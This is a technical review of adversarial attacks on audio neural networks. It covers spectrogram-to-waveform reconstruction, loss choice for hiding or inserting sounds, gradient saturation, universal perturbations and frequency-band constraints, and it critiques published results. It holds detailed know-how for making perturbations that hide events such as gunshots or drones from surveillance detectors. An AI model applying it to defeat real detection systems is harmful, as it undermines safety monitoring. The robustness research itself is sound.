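In *Adversarial Attacks Against Audio Surveillance Systems* (2022), Ntalampiras found it much easier to cause false alarms than to hide gunshots and car crashes. He trained a convolutional network on about four hours of sound effects to separate those events from ordinary city noise, and it was right 99.1% of the time. He then applied four attacks from image recognition to its log-mel spectrograms. The best of them, which changes a limited number of pixels, turned nearly every background sound into a false alarm. The best attack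 for hiding events concealed only about 15% of them, even at the greatest strength he tried. The physics of added sound can't explain this difference, because the attacks changed the spectrograms directly.

Ntalampiras also found that the attacks tended to add new elements to the spectrogram rather than distort existing ones, mostly at low frequencies. He edited images, in which a pixel is as easy to darken as to brighten, so the asymmetry in the table doesn't explain this pattern, although the two look similar. He suggests that abrupt sounds are inherently hard to smooth away. The attacks themselves may be part of the cause. Raising their strength from 0.1 to 0.5 hardly changed the false-alarm success rate, so something other than perturbation size was limiting the weaker attacks. A very confident network can leave an attacker with almost no gradient to follow, depending on the loss. Hiding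 a sound would presumably have been harder still if he had allowed the attacks only to add sound.

### Images that belong to no sound

An attack that alters the spectrogram as an image must then convert it back to a waveform, but most altered images match no waveform exactly because the STFT windows overlap. A set of complex cells is consistent if it is the STFT of some waveform. *Consistent ICA* (2020), a paper on separating mixed sounds, tests for consistency by applying the inverse STFT and then the STFT. This leaves a consistent set unchanged and removes from any other set the part that no waveform could produce.

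That part can be large. In the one-second clip from the drone detector, each of the 100 windows holds 400 real numbers, counting real and imaginary parts. These 40,000 numbers come from 16,000 samples, so the consistent sets fill only 16,000 of the 40,000 dimensions. A random change to the cells would lose about 60% of its energy when converted to a waveform and back. An adversarial change might lose more or less because it isn't random, but the gradient of an image network is computed without accounting for the overlap between windows.

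The picture also has no phase. If the attacker has the original recording, they can borrow its phase. Otherwise they have to estimate one, usually with the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which repeats two projections. In the notation of *Deep Griffin-Lim Iteration* (2019),

X^(m+1) = P_C(P_A(X^(m)))

Here P_A replaces the magnitude of every cell with the one in the picture and keeps the current phase. P_C then makes the result consistent, using the same inverse STFT and STFT as in the test, which changes the magnitudes again. *GLA-Grad++* (2025) explains that the algorithm starts from random phases and reaches only a local minimum of the mismatch. If the magnitude spectrogram was created artificially, the algorithm may never produce high-quality audio, however long it runs, according to *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018). An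 adversarial image is artificial in this sense. Griffin-Lim returns a sound whose spectrogram is close to the altered one, and the small differences may undo the attack.

Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tried to carry image attacks over to audio. They used a standard collection of 1,000 music clips in ten genres, cut each 30-second clip into overlapping five-second segments, and combined the predictions for the segments. One network classified spectrograms and another classified raw waveforms. Under an attack that takes repeated small steps, the spectrogram network's accuracy fell from 81.87% to 12.09% on mel spectrograms and from 75.84% to 11.58% on plain STFT spectrograms. Guessing among the ten genres would give 10%.

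Koerich and colleagues then rebuilt audio from the altered STFT spectrograms with the original phase and gave it to the waveform network. Its accuracy was 78.29% on audio rebuilt from unaltered spectrograms and 27.91% after a one-step attack. The rebuilt audio therefore lowered the accuracy of a network the attack had not targeted, but it is unclear how much of the adversarial pattern survived, because they did not give the rebuilt audio back to the image network. Ordinary noise at the same level as the perturbation, about 15 dB below the music, might also have lowered the accuracy, but they did not test it. The repeated-step attack produced a quieter perturbation, 20 dB below the music, and reduced the waveform network's accuracy to 33.35%. Four listeners heard a difference in every pair of original and altered clips, mostly as a faint background noise.

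The mel spectrograms never reached that stage. Koerich and colleagues had to rebuild them with Griffin-Lim, and even the unaltered ones came back so noisy that they left them out of the test. The SNR between the original audio and the rebuilt audio averaged 8.7 dB. The adversarial change was about 43 dB below the rebuilt audio, so the error from rebuilding had roughly 50 times the amplitude of the attack. (The comparison is a little harsh, because this kind of SNR counts shifts in phase as noise even if nobody can hear them.)

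An attacker with a speaker has to play the difference between the original recording and the rebuilt one, because they can't replace the original. That difference includes the whole rebuilding error. If they rebuilt the audio with Griffin-Lim, almost everything they played would be error.

An attacker can reduce the problem by making the spectrogram consistent at every step of the search instead of once at the end. Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen did this in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (2015), years before most work on audio attacks. Each round of their attack took a gradient step on the magnitudes, set negative values to zero, attached the original phase, applied one inverse STFT and STFT, and then limited the size of the change. The search could therefore correct for whatever the two transforms removed.

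With effectively no limit on the perturbation's loudness, the attack cut a network's accuracy from 63% to 3% at an average SNR of 37.8 dB. The network classified Latin music one 46-millisecond window at a time. The attack was less effective against a convolutional network that processed 100 windows together. It cut that network's accuracy from 63% to 21%, with perturbations 28 dB louder relative to the music. Kereliuk and colleagues could hear the distortion but described it as very minor.

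*Beyond Lp clipping* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) combined the two routes in an attack on speech recognisers. The attack computed the gradient on the waveform, took its STFT, reshaped the magnitudes to suit human hearing, and used Griffin-Lim to return to a waveform in every round. It produced the target words in 100% of cases against one recogniser and 76% against another.

In *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022) ran six image attacks on networks that classify environmental sounds, with fooling scores mostly above 0.9 out of 1. They call spectrogram and signal "bijectively convertible" and say that rebuilding the signal poses no technical difficulty. That would be true of an unaltered complex STFT, but their networks classified images interpolated to 128 × 128 pixels. Many different sounds can share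 such an image, and many altered images match no sound at all. The scores therefore measure the robustness of image classifiers and provide little evidence about whether a sound could fool them.

### Attacks of 2025 and 2026

Several recent attacks search for the perturbation in another representation and convert the result to a waveform. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann, 2025) perturbs the complex STFT, including its phase, to try to make networks that remove noise from speech output a different sentence. With no limit on the perturbation, speech recognisers transcribed one network's output with 2% of words differing from the attacker's sentence, but the perturbation was louder than the original recording. With quieter perturbations, the error rose to 20% at an average SNR of 12.9 dB and 45% at 21.2 dB, and the attack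 failed at 32.5 dB.

Including the phase makes Griffin-Lim unnecessary, but the perturbation must still be consistent. Makarov and colleagues' published update rule limits the perturbation's energy but has no step that keeps it consistent. The networks may therefore have received cell values that no recording could produce, in which case the attack would be somewhat weaker on actual audio.

*Silence-the-Mimic* (2026), which uses perturbations to protect voices from cloning, also works in the STFT and returns to a waveform with the inverse transform. It uses windows whose overlapping fades add up to a constant, which lets the inverse STFT recover the original waveform exactly, but altered cells still lose their inconsistent part. The safe order is to convert to a waveform, recompute the spectrogram from it, and then evaluate the loss.

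In *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026) trained a network to perturb the compressed representation inside an audio codec. The codec's decoder turns the result into a waveform, and the gradient runs back through the logarithm, mel bands, STFT and decoder. The trained network needs no search for each new clip. On a collection of city sounds in ten classes, it succeeded in 99% of cases and took 4 milliseconds per clip. The Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded in 95% and took 6 seconds.

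Projected gradient descent succeeded only 50% of the time, but the comparison is unfair. Bhattacharya and colleagues set its step size equal to the cap on the whole perturbation, so a single step could move the perturbation at a sample from zero to the limit, and the search could hardly refine it. They also report no SNR or listening test for any of the attacks, and an attack that is allowed to be louder should succeed more often.

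*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) perturbs features that a speech network extracts and turns them back into audio with a vocoder, a network that generates waveforms. The optimisation includes the vocoder, so it takes the vocoder's errors into account. The attack raised the word error rate of a Whisper speech recogniser trained on adversarial examples from 6% to 71%, while projected gradient descent on the waveform raised it to only 9%. The two attacks limit different quantities, so here too part of the gap could arise because the feature attack changes the sound more.

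Codecs and vocoders generate an entirely new waveform, which suits an attacker who uploads a file. An attacker beside a microphone would again have to play the difference between the new waveform and the old one, including every decoder error, so optimising δ directly remains the more natural method there.

Researchers who study robustness without a speaker in mind often perturb the spectrogram instead of the sound. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) describes attacks that apply projected gradient descent to the spectrogram. Tests of this kind allow images that no sound can produce, but they usually limit how far each pixel may move, which is different from limiting loudness. Under a cap of 3 dB per pixel, an attacker may darken a cell of amplitude 1 by 3 dB, which in sound would take an opposing wave of amplitude 0.29.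 The same cap rules out adding a wave of amplitude 0.01 to a cell of amplitude 0.001, because that would brighten it by about 20 dB. A network that withstands every image within the cap could therefore still misclassify a recording when someone plays a faint hiss.

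## Choosing the loss for a present-or-absent decision

An attacker can backpropagate any loss through the spectrogram, and many reuse the loss used to train the detector, as Bassett and colleagues did in their simulated ocean. The choice of loss hardly matters for one recording and one score, but it matters much more when one sound has to work on many recordings or time frames, or when the attacker also penalises loudness.

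### Four ways to hide a sound

For a detector with score z and probability p, the training loss is usually binary cross-entropy, which covers both labels in one formula:

ℓ = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

An attacker who wants to hide a sound that is present could:

- maximise −log p, the cross-entropy with the true label, y = 1
- minimise −log(1 − p), the cross-entropy with the label they want, y = 0
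- minimise the score z itself
- minimise the capped margin, max(z − z*, −κ)

In the capped margin, z* is the score at the detector's threshold. The loss is positive while the detector still reports the sound, and it stops falling once the score is κ below the threshold. To cause a false alarm, the attacker would reverse the signs and raise z, or minimise −log p.

### One recording, one direction

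Let ℓ(z) be any loss whose slope ℓ′(z) is never zero. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the samples of the perturbation is

∇ℓ = ℓ′(z) · ∇z

For a one-second clip, ∇z has 16,000 entries, and ℓ′(z) is a single number that multiplies all of them, so it can scale or reverse the gradient but can't otherwise change its direction. To lower z, the attacker either maximises a loss that falls as z rises or minimises one that rises with z, and both mean moving along −∇z.

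If ℓ always falls as z rises, the δ in the constraint set C that makes ℓ largest also makes z smallest, so the best possible perturbation is the same for every such loss. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) uses this fact to minimize the score instead of maximizing the logistic loss.

The gradients differ in length. The slopes with respect to z are −(1 − p) for −log p, p for −log(1 − p), and 1 for z. At p = 0.99, an attack that takes plain gradient steps moves 100 times more slowly with −log p than with z. An attack that uses only the sign of each entry takes the same steps with both. Methods that combine gradients from several steps, such as momentum or L-BFGS, may follow somewhat different paths, because the loss changes how much each past gradient counts.

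The condition on the slope excludes some common losses. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) lists the logistic, exponential and hinge losses as functions of a single margin. The logistic loss is the same as binary cross-entropy. The hinge loss for a sound that is present is max(0, 1 − z), where z is the score. It is flat above z = 1, so an attacker who starts at a score of 4.6 and tries to maximise the loss gets no gradient.

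Some detectors produce two scores, one for "present" and one for "absent". The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so the same argument holds. The argument fails with three classes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with a linear classifier and perturbations of length 0.8. The perturbation that maximises cross-entropy is (0, 0.8), and the classifier still chooses the right class. Maximising the margin of the highest-scoring wrong class over the right one gives (0.8, 0.8)/√2, which changes the decision. Cross-entropy can grow when several wrong classes each gain a little, even if none of them overtakes the right one, but a present-or-absent detector has only one wrong class.

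### Gradients that round to zero

Rounding can make the gradient of cross-entropy exactly zero. In single precision (32 bits), neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 2^(−23) apart, so the sum 1 + e^(−z) in the sigmoid rounds to 1 when the score z is above about 16.6. Then p is exactly 1 and the slope 1 − p is exactly 0. In 16-bit arithmetic, this happens above a score of about 7.6. An attacker who maximises −log p then has no gradient to follow and may conclude that the detector is robust.

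The failure comes from the subtraction. A program that calculates the same slope as 1/(1 + e^z) still gets a nonzero value for scores up to about 88. Differentiating z directly avoids the problem entirely.

Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated the effect on an image classifier in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They divided its scores by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which leaves every decision unchanged, and ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy. With the original scores, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective, but rescaling alone made it work.

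Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, compared losses on a range of defended image classifiers. One network, apparently the same one, kept 79.12% accuracy under a cross-entropy attack but 40.07% under a margin attack. On the others, accuracy under the two attacks differed by less than three percentage points, and the margin attack was sometimes slightly weaker. Saturation therefore seems uncommon among these networks, but it can make a weak defence look strong where it occurs.

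Ordinary two-class detectors can saturate without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients from networks trained to tell marked from unmarked ballots. Its remedy started from the difference of logits ratio, a loss that Croce and Hein designed so that rescaling the scores would not affect it:

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i over i ≠ y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. A two-class detector has no third-highest score. Using the second-highest instead doesn't help, because the ratio is then always 1 or −1, so its gradient is zero. The ballot study kept only the numerator, which is the ordinary margin.

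*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) also recommends working with the scores, since they vary roughly linearly with the input while the loss can vary exponentially. Common software averages the loss over a batch, which can make small gradients even smaller. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes a drop in attack strength to this averaging. Summing the losses instead avoids the problem without extra computation.

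### Stopping at the right threshold

The slope of −log p is smallest when the detector is confidently right and approaches its maximum size after the decision has flipped. An attack that maximises −log p therefore starts slowly and keeps pushing the score hard after the flip, when moving it further achieves nothing. The first underwater attack, for example, moved the score three times as far as necessary.

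The extra push requires more energy. If the score falls in proportion to the perturbation's amplitude, a third of the amplitude would have been enough, which is 9.5 dB quieter. This assumption is reasonable as a first estimate because Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the score changed almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. A log spectrogram would make the relationship somewhat less linear.

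An attacker can save this energy by checking the decision after every step and stopping when it changes, or by scaling down the finished perturbation until it only just works. The capped margin has a similar effect, because its slope is zero below the cap and it stops adding to the perturbation.

Setting κ = 0 gives the quietest result, but the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that any slight further change may restore the original decision. *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019) describes an attack on a detector of malicious network traffic, where delays between attacker and victim would alter the timing of the packets. The attack therefore aimed for a score of −0.2 instead of 0, or 55% confidence that the traffic was harmless. Sound in the open air varies too. If background noise added normally distributed variation with a standard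 deviation of 1 to a detector's score, the attacker would need κ of about 1.6 to keep the sound hidden 95% of the time.

All of this depends on measuring from the detector's real threshold. A builder who can tolerate false alarms might set it at p = 0.1, a score of −2.2, while another might set it at p = 0.9, a score of 2.2. To hide a sound that starts at 4.6, an attacker must lower the score by 6.8 in the first case and 2.4 in the second. Under the same linear assumption, the first case needs a perturbation about 9 dB larger. An experimenter who counts every result below 0.5 as a success will overstate how well an attack hides sounds from the first detector and understate it for the second. For attacks that cause false alarms, counting every result above 0.5 as a success produces the opposite errors.

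Cross-entropy has a threshold of 0.5 built in, because its slope passes one half at z = 0. Replacing z with z − z* in the loss moves that point to the detector's real threshold, z*.

### When loudness is part of the loss

Instead of capping loudness, an attacker can minimise a sum of loudness and c times the loss, where the constant c sets their relative importance. The size of the loss gradient then affects the direction of each step, because the gradients of the two terms are added.

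Suppose the score z falls linearly with the perturbation's amplitude s, so that z = 4.6 − s in suitable units, and that we measure loudness by s². The quietest perturbation that brings the score to 0 has s = 4.6. With a capped margin (z* = 0, κ = 0), every c of at least 9.2 gives exactly that amplitude.

Maximising −log p works much worse. At silence its pull is only 0.01c, so the loudness term soon stops the attack. Gradient descent gets past that point only if c is above about 75, and the pull then becomes so strong that the attack settles at s ≈ 38, about eight times the necessary amplitude (18 dB too loud). Keeping the quietest successful version found along the way would avoid much of the excess. Minimising −log(1 − p) avoids this problem because its pull is strongest at the start. A c just above 18.4 takes the score slightly past 0.

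Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for changing an image's label on real networks and found that the worst produced three times as much distortion as the best. For their cross-entropy objective, the average gradient was about 2^(−20) near the original image and 2^(−1) at the nearest adversarial one. A constant large enough to start the attack was therefore about a million times too large by the end.

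On handwritten digits, that objective needed an average distortion of 2.46 to reach the easiest wrong label and 7.76 to reach the hardest, compared with 1.94 and 6.03 for the margin. The objective's tiny initial gradient suggests that it corresponds to maximising −log p for the correct label. An objective based on the logarithm of the wrong label's probability came much closer to the margin, at 1.97 and 6.42, as expected from the simple model.

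### One sound for many recordings

A universal perturbation has to work on many recordings at once, and so does a sound meant to work in many rooms. The attacker adds up the losses, and the gradient of the sum is a weighted sum of the individual gradients ∇z. These gradients usually point in different directions, so the weights affect the direction of the sum.

Consider three recordings of the target sound with a detector threshold of 0.5. The detector still reports the first with p = 0.99 (a score of 4.6), reports the second with p = 0.6, and misses the third, at p = 0.0001 (a score of −9.2). Each loss gives them these weights:

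| What the attacker does | p = 0.99 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise −log p | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.9999 |
| Minimise −log(1 − p) | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.0001 |
| Minimise z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimise the capped margin (κ = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimise p | 0.0099 | 0.24 | 0.0001 |

Maximising −log p gives the recording that the detector already misses 100 times the weight of the one it reports most confidently, whereas minimising −log(1 − p) gives the confident detection 9,900 times the weight of the missed one. Both are cross-entropy losses, and with a single recording their gradients would point in the same direction.

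Suppose one perturbation gives two recordings scores of 4.6 and −9.2, and another gives both a score of −1. The first hides the sound in only one recording, while the second hides it in both. The sum of −log p is 9.2 for the first and 2.6 for the second, so an attacker who maximises it chooses the worse perturbation. Minimising the sum of raw scores also favours the first. Minimising the sum of −log(1 − p), or of capped margins, favours the second.

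*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) calls this a "winner-takes-all tendency" and caps the loss of each input. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) also caps the loss of each input. Its universal perturbations were more successful against a 1,000-class image classifier with a cap of 9 than with no cap. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) limits the scores instead, for the same reason.

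Capping −log p at 9 would be a poor choice for a present-or-absent detector, because −log p reaches 9 only at p ≈ 0.0001, long after the decision has flipped. The cap also doesn't fix the opposite problem, which is that −log p gives little weight to confident detections.

The best weights depend on how many of the detector's decisions the attacker can realistically reverse. If the attacker can reverse all of them, minimising −log(1 − p) or the capped margin makes sense. With a tight loudness limit, some drones passing directly overhead may be impossible to hide, and both losses would give most of the weight to those recordings. Minimising p instead gives the most weight to recordings near the threshold.

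Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, studied attacks on networks that label every pixel of an image, an extreme case in which one perturbation must reverse 100,000 or more decisions. They tried a cross-entropy loss that leaves out pixels the network already mislabels, and a bounded loss whose gradient fades for those pixels. At one perturbation strength, the better of two earlier attacks reduced the share of pixels that an undefended network labeled correctly from 93.4% to 43.0%. Leaving out the mislabeled pixels reduced it to 33.2%, and the bounded loss reduced it to 36.7%.

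The attack in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* maximises the detector's training loss over all bird species together, so it may also keep raising the loss on decisions it has already reversed.

### Many decisions within one recording

Speech recognisers make a decision for every short frame of sound, so even a single recording involves a sum over frames. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) first attacked a recogniser using its training loss. They noted that if the attacker wants "ABCD" and the network already outputs "ABCX", minimising this loss still makes the A more like an A. They then switched to a margin for each frame that becomes zero once the target character has the highest score. (The printed formula has its sign reversed.) The average perturbation fell from 31 to 38 dB below the recording,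 which is less than half its earlier amplitude.

The gain may not come entirely from the loss. The second attack started from the first attack's result, so it had more time to improve, and it set a separate constant c for each character. It also worked reliably only against the simpler of two methods for turning the network's output into text.

Sound event detectors make a separate present-or-absent decision for each kind of sound in each frame. Their output is a grid with time on one axis and events such as "door open" and "dog barking" on the other. An attacker might want to delete "door open" for three seconds without changing the rest of the grid, because an implausible detection elsewhere could give them away.

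Su and colleagues divided the loss accordingly in October 2025. Let p be the probability in a cell of the grid after the attack, q the probability before it, and y* the value the attacker wants, 0 to delete an event or 1 to insert one. T is the set of cells to change. The attack minimises L_adv + α · L_pre, where

L_adv = −Σ [y* log p + (1 − y*) log(1 − p)] over the cells in T

L_pre = −Σ [q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)] over all other cells

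When the goal is to delete an event, the adversarial loss L_adv reduces to −log(1 − p), which gives most weight to frames where the detector still reports the event. The preservation loss L_pre has slope p − q with respect to each score, so the slope is zero for a cell that has not changed and grows in size as p moves away from q.

Su and colleagues tested this on an older network with convolutional and recurrent layers (CRNN) and a newer transformer (ATST-SED), with three-second edits. They compared it with an adaptation of Carlini and Wagner's attack that perturbs the whole clip, with FAAG, which perturbs only part of it, and with ARO, which was designed to carry over between models. Success is the share of target cells that changed as intended, and unintended edits are the share of other cells that changed:

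| Network | Attack | Success | Unintended edits | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | Carlini and Wagner | 91.30% | 12.23% | 12.96 dB |
| CRNN | FAAG | 76.65% | 2.13% | 19.42 dB |
| CRNN | ARO | 92.79% | 14.56% | 10.00 dB |
| CRNN | With preservation loss | 81.81% | 5.18% | 20.16 dB |
| ATST-SED | Carlini and Wagner | 99.11% | 3.57% | 9.32 dB |
| ATST-SED | FAAG | 50.86% | 0.52% | 13.55 dB |
| ATST-SED | ARO | 99.20% | 3.55% | 7.28 dB |
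| ATST-SED | With preservation loss | 91.77% | 0.67% | 13.55 dB |

On the transformer, the new attack kept most of the baseline's success and made less than a fifth as many unintended edits as the baseline. The result on the CRNN is less impressive than it looks, because the target was only about 2% of the grid's cells, judging by the reported figures. Out of every 1,000 cells, the new attack changed about 16 of the 20 it was meant to change and about 51 others. The baseline changed 18 of the 20 and about 120 others.

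The small target also undermines the paper's main measure, editing precision, which is the share of all cells that end up as the attacker intended. An attack that did nothing would score about 98% on the CRNN, higher than the 94.56% scored by the attack with the preservation loss.

The attacks also differ in more than the preservation loss. The new attack perturbs only the three-second stretch, which raises its SNR and should by itself reduce changes elsewhere. Varying α with everything else fixed is a better test. Su and colleagues tried eight values and found a trade-off between success and avoiding unintended edits. They chose α = 10 for the CRNN and 50 for the transformer.

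Making three two-second edits at once hardly changed the new attack's results on the CRNN, where it had 82.96% success and 4.53% unintended edits. On the transformer, its unintended edits rose to only 1.06%, while the baseline's rose to 9.22%.

These success rates are measured per frame, so hiding 82% of an event's frames may not hide the event. If a detector raises an alarm whenever any frame crosses the threshold, the attacker has to push the highest-scoring frame below it, so the natural loss is the capped margin of that frame. If the detector requires a run of consecutive frames above the threshold, the attacker only has to break up the run.

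## Restricting the perturbation to an allowed frequency band

A speaker reproduces some frequencies badly or not at all, and a defender can filter out frequencies that the detector doesn't need. Any part of a perturbation at those frequencies is wasted, so an attacker may want to keep the whole perturbation within the remaining band. This restriction can weaken the attack, because the detector may be easiest to fool at frequencies outside the band. The size of this effect depends on the band, the detector and how the attacker imposes the restriction, since several common methods let frequencies outside the band through.

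### Ways to impose a band

The simplest exact method takes the Fourier transform of the whole perturbation at once, not window by window, and deletes the forbidden coefficients. For a perturbation of M samples,

δ̂(k) = Σₘ δ(m) · e^(−2πi·k·m/M)

δ ← inverse transform of b(k) · δ̂(k)

where b(k) is 1 inside the band and 0 outside. If the perturbation lasts one second, coefficient k belongs to a frequency of k Hz. The result is the nearest signal, in energy, that has no forbidden coefficients, so the deletion is a true projection. If the speaker plays the perturbation in an endless loop, the sound contains nothing outside the band. If it plays only once, the abrupt start and end spread a little energy to other frequencies.

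An attacker can reach the same signals by adding up permitted sine waves:

δ(m) = Σ [a(f) · cos(2πf·m/R) + c(f) · sin(2πf·m/R)] over all f in the band

Here R is the sampling rate. The optimiser adjusts only the amplitudes a and c, so the perturbation contains no forbidden frequencies. An attack on a drone localisation network uses such a sine basis. A band B hertz wide leaves about 2BT adjustable numbers in T seconds, because a one-second signal can hold one independent frequency per hertz, each with two adjustable numbers. For a one-second clip at 16,000 samples per second, a band from 1,000 to 4,000 Hz leaves about 6,000 adjustable numbers out of 16,000.

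Yakura and Sakuma's attack on speech recognition used that band, but imposed it with a band-pass filter inside the optimisation. With this method the optimiser adjusts a free signal v, and the perturbation is v after filtering:

δ(m) = Σⱼ h(j) · v(m − j)

where h is the filter's impulse response. The gradient passes back through the filter just as it does through the STFT. A practical filter weakens forbidden frequencies instead of removing them, so the limit is only approximate. If the filter weakens them by 60 dB, a thousandth of their amplitude remains, and an optimiser that rescales its steps can enlarge v at those frequencies to compensate.

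A penalty is looser still. It adds the forbidden energy to the loss, multiplied by a constant β:

minimise attack loss + β · Σ |δ̂(k)|² over all forbidden k

The optimiser will leave some energy outside the allowed band whenever that energy lowers the attack loss by more than it raises the penalty. Some spectral penalties do not limit the band at all. *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations* (2021) adds the mean of |STFT(δ)| to the loss so that speech recognisers can still transcribe the altered recording. This term weights all frequencies equally, so it makes the perturbation quieter without confining it to a band.

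Other attacks mask the STFT. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Hear You*, change only the magnitudes in chosen rows and keep the original phase φ:

X′ = (|X| + b · Δ) · e^(iφ)

where Δ is the change and b is again 1 for permitted rows and 0 for the rest. An inverse STFT then produces the waveform. Because the windows are short, each row covers a range of frequencies, and some energy ends up just outside the band. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026), which attacks detectors of synthetic singing, uses a mask that follows the recording and permits only the bands where the singing is already loud. The attack applies the mask to the random starting signal, to every gradient and after every update. Masking the gradients alone would leave whatever forbidden energy the random start contained.

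Bassett and colleagues also defined their band through the STFT, but they solved for permitted waveforms instead of masking cells. They stacked the real and imaginary parts of the forbidden rows, for every window, into one matrix A. An interfering signal f satisfies the constraint if A·f = 0, and the set of all such signals is the null space of A. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, yields perpendicular directions V₀ that span this space. The attack replaces each gradient g with its projection:

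g ← V₀V₀ᵀg

The optimisation starts from silence and takes only permitted steps, so the finished signal satisfies A·f = 0 exactly. However, this constraint is not a true band limit.

### Adding a maximum amplitude

A speaker also has a maximum output. The simplest way to model this is to cap every sample, |δ(m)| ≤ ε, but clipping to the cap can add frequencies outside the band, and filtering them out can push the perturbation back over the cap. Suppose the band runs from 1,000 to 4,000 Hz and the perturbation is a 2,000 Hz tone with an amplitude far above the cap. Clipping turns the tone into nearly a square wave, which has a component at 6,000 Hz a third as strong as the one at 2,000 Hz. Filtering removes the 6,000 Hz component, but the remaining tone peaks at 4/π ≈ 1.27 times the cap.

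A quick remedy is to filter the perturbation and then scale all of it down until its highest peak is within the amplitude limit. Scaling creates no new frequencies, so the frequency and amplitude limits both hold exactly, but a single high peak makes the rest of the perturbation quieter too.

Dykstra's algorithm, a standard way to combine projections, finds the nearest signal that satisfies both limits. It starts with x equal to the perturbation and a correction r equal to zero, and repeats three steps:

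y = clip(x + r)

r ← x + r − y

x ← band projection of y

The correction r carries what clipping removed into the next round. Without it, alternating between the two steps still leads to a signal within both limits, but usually not the nearest one. The algorithm only approaches its answer, so the attacker has to scale the result down slightly at the end to satisfy the cap exactly.

Many attacks take only the sign of each gradient entry, which distorts the signal much as clipping does, so the filter has to come afterwards. A limit on total energy is easier to combine with a frequency band, because filtering once and then scaling down gives the nearest signal that meets both limits. Masks and caps on individual pixels don't interfere with each other either. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* combines the two in a mel spectrogram, with the usual risk that no sound produces the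 altered image.

### How little the underwater band forbids

Bassett and colleagues don't count how many signals their band of 100 to 6,000 Hz excludes, but readers can work this out from the published settings. The upper limit has no effect, because the simulation has 6,000 samples per second and a sampled signal can't contain frequencies above half its sampling rate, which here is 3,000 Hz.

The 129 rows of the spectrogram are 3,000/128 ≈ 23.4 Hz apart, so only five lie below 100 Hz, at 0, 23.4, 46.9, 70.3 and 93.8 Hz. In each window, the row at 0 Hz imposes one condition because its value is always real, and the other four impose two each, one for the real part and one for the imaginary part. That makes 9 conditions per window, or 846 over 94 windows. The interferer's signal has 6,000 samples, so at least 5,154 dimensions, or 86%, remain free. The number is effectively higher because several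 of the nine conditions nearly repeat one another, since a window lasts 10.7 milliseconds and even the highest forbidden frequency completes only one cycle in that time.

A limit on the whole second at once would forbid the coefficients from 0 to 99 Hz, which takes 1 + 2 × 99 = 199 conditions. The window-by-window constraint has up to four times as many, and yet it lets low frequencies through. The reason is the shape of the window:

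w(n) = ½ − ½ cos(2πn/63), for n = 0 to 63

The window is zero at both ends. With the published settings, 94 windows of 64 samples are just enough to span the 6,000 samples without overlapping, so no other window covers the samples at each window's ends.

Suppose the interferer emits an impulse, a single nonzero sample, there. An impulse has equal energy at every frequency, including those below 100 Hz, but each window multiplies it by zero, so A·f = 0 still holds. An impulse at the start of every window would repeat 93.75 times a second, producing a buzz with a strong component at 93.75 Hz, one of the five forbidden frequencies.

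The detector would receive the buzz. Sound takes about 278 samples to travel from the interferer to the detector, so an impulse emitted at the start of one window arrives 22 samples into a later one, where the weight is about 0.8. Bassett and colleagues don't say whether any of their interfering signals used this gap. The projection doesn't change the gradient at those samples, so nothing in the method discouraged it.

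The constraint also blocks sounds that it should permit. A 64-sample window barely separates 120 Hz from 94 Hz, so a steady 120 Hz tone appears in the 94 Hz row at about 95% of its full strength. The interferer therefore can't emit that tone, although it lies inside the stated band. Overlapping windows would close the gap at the edges but would not fix this blurring. Deleting coefficients from the transform of the whole signal avoids both problems.

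### Fooling a detector from outside the target's frequencies

GoogLeNet misclassified the underwater study's 70 Hz tone even though the constraint covers the rows around 70 Hz. Small additions elsewhere in the spectrogram most likely affected the classification more than the tone did.

The short windows may also have helped. They spread a 70 Hz tone up to about 260 Hz, so the interferer can alter roughly half of the spectrogram rows where the tone appears. At a twentieth of the tone's amplitude, it could change the brightest of those rows by only about half a decibel, but it could change the faint ones at the edge of the spread by more. Cancellation through leakage at the window edges can't explain the result, because the interferer was far too weak to cancel the tone at any frequency.

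A speaker that can't reproduce a target's frequencies may therefore still hide the target. How far this applies to real detectors is uncertain, because these networks had only learned to tell low tones from high ones.

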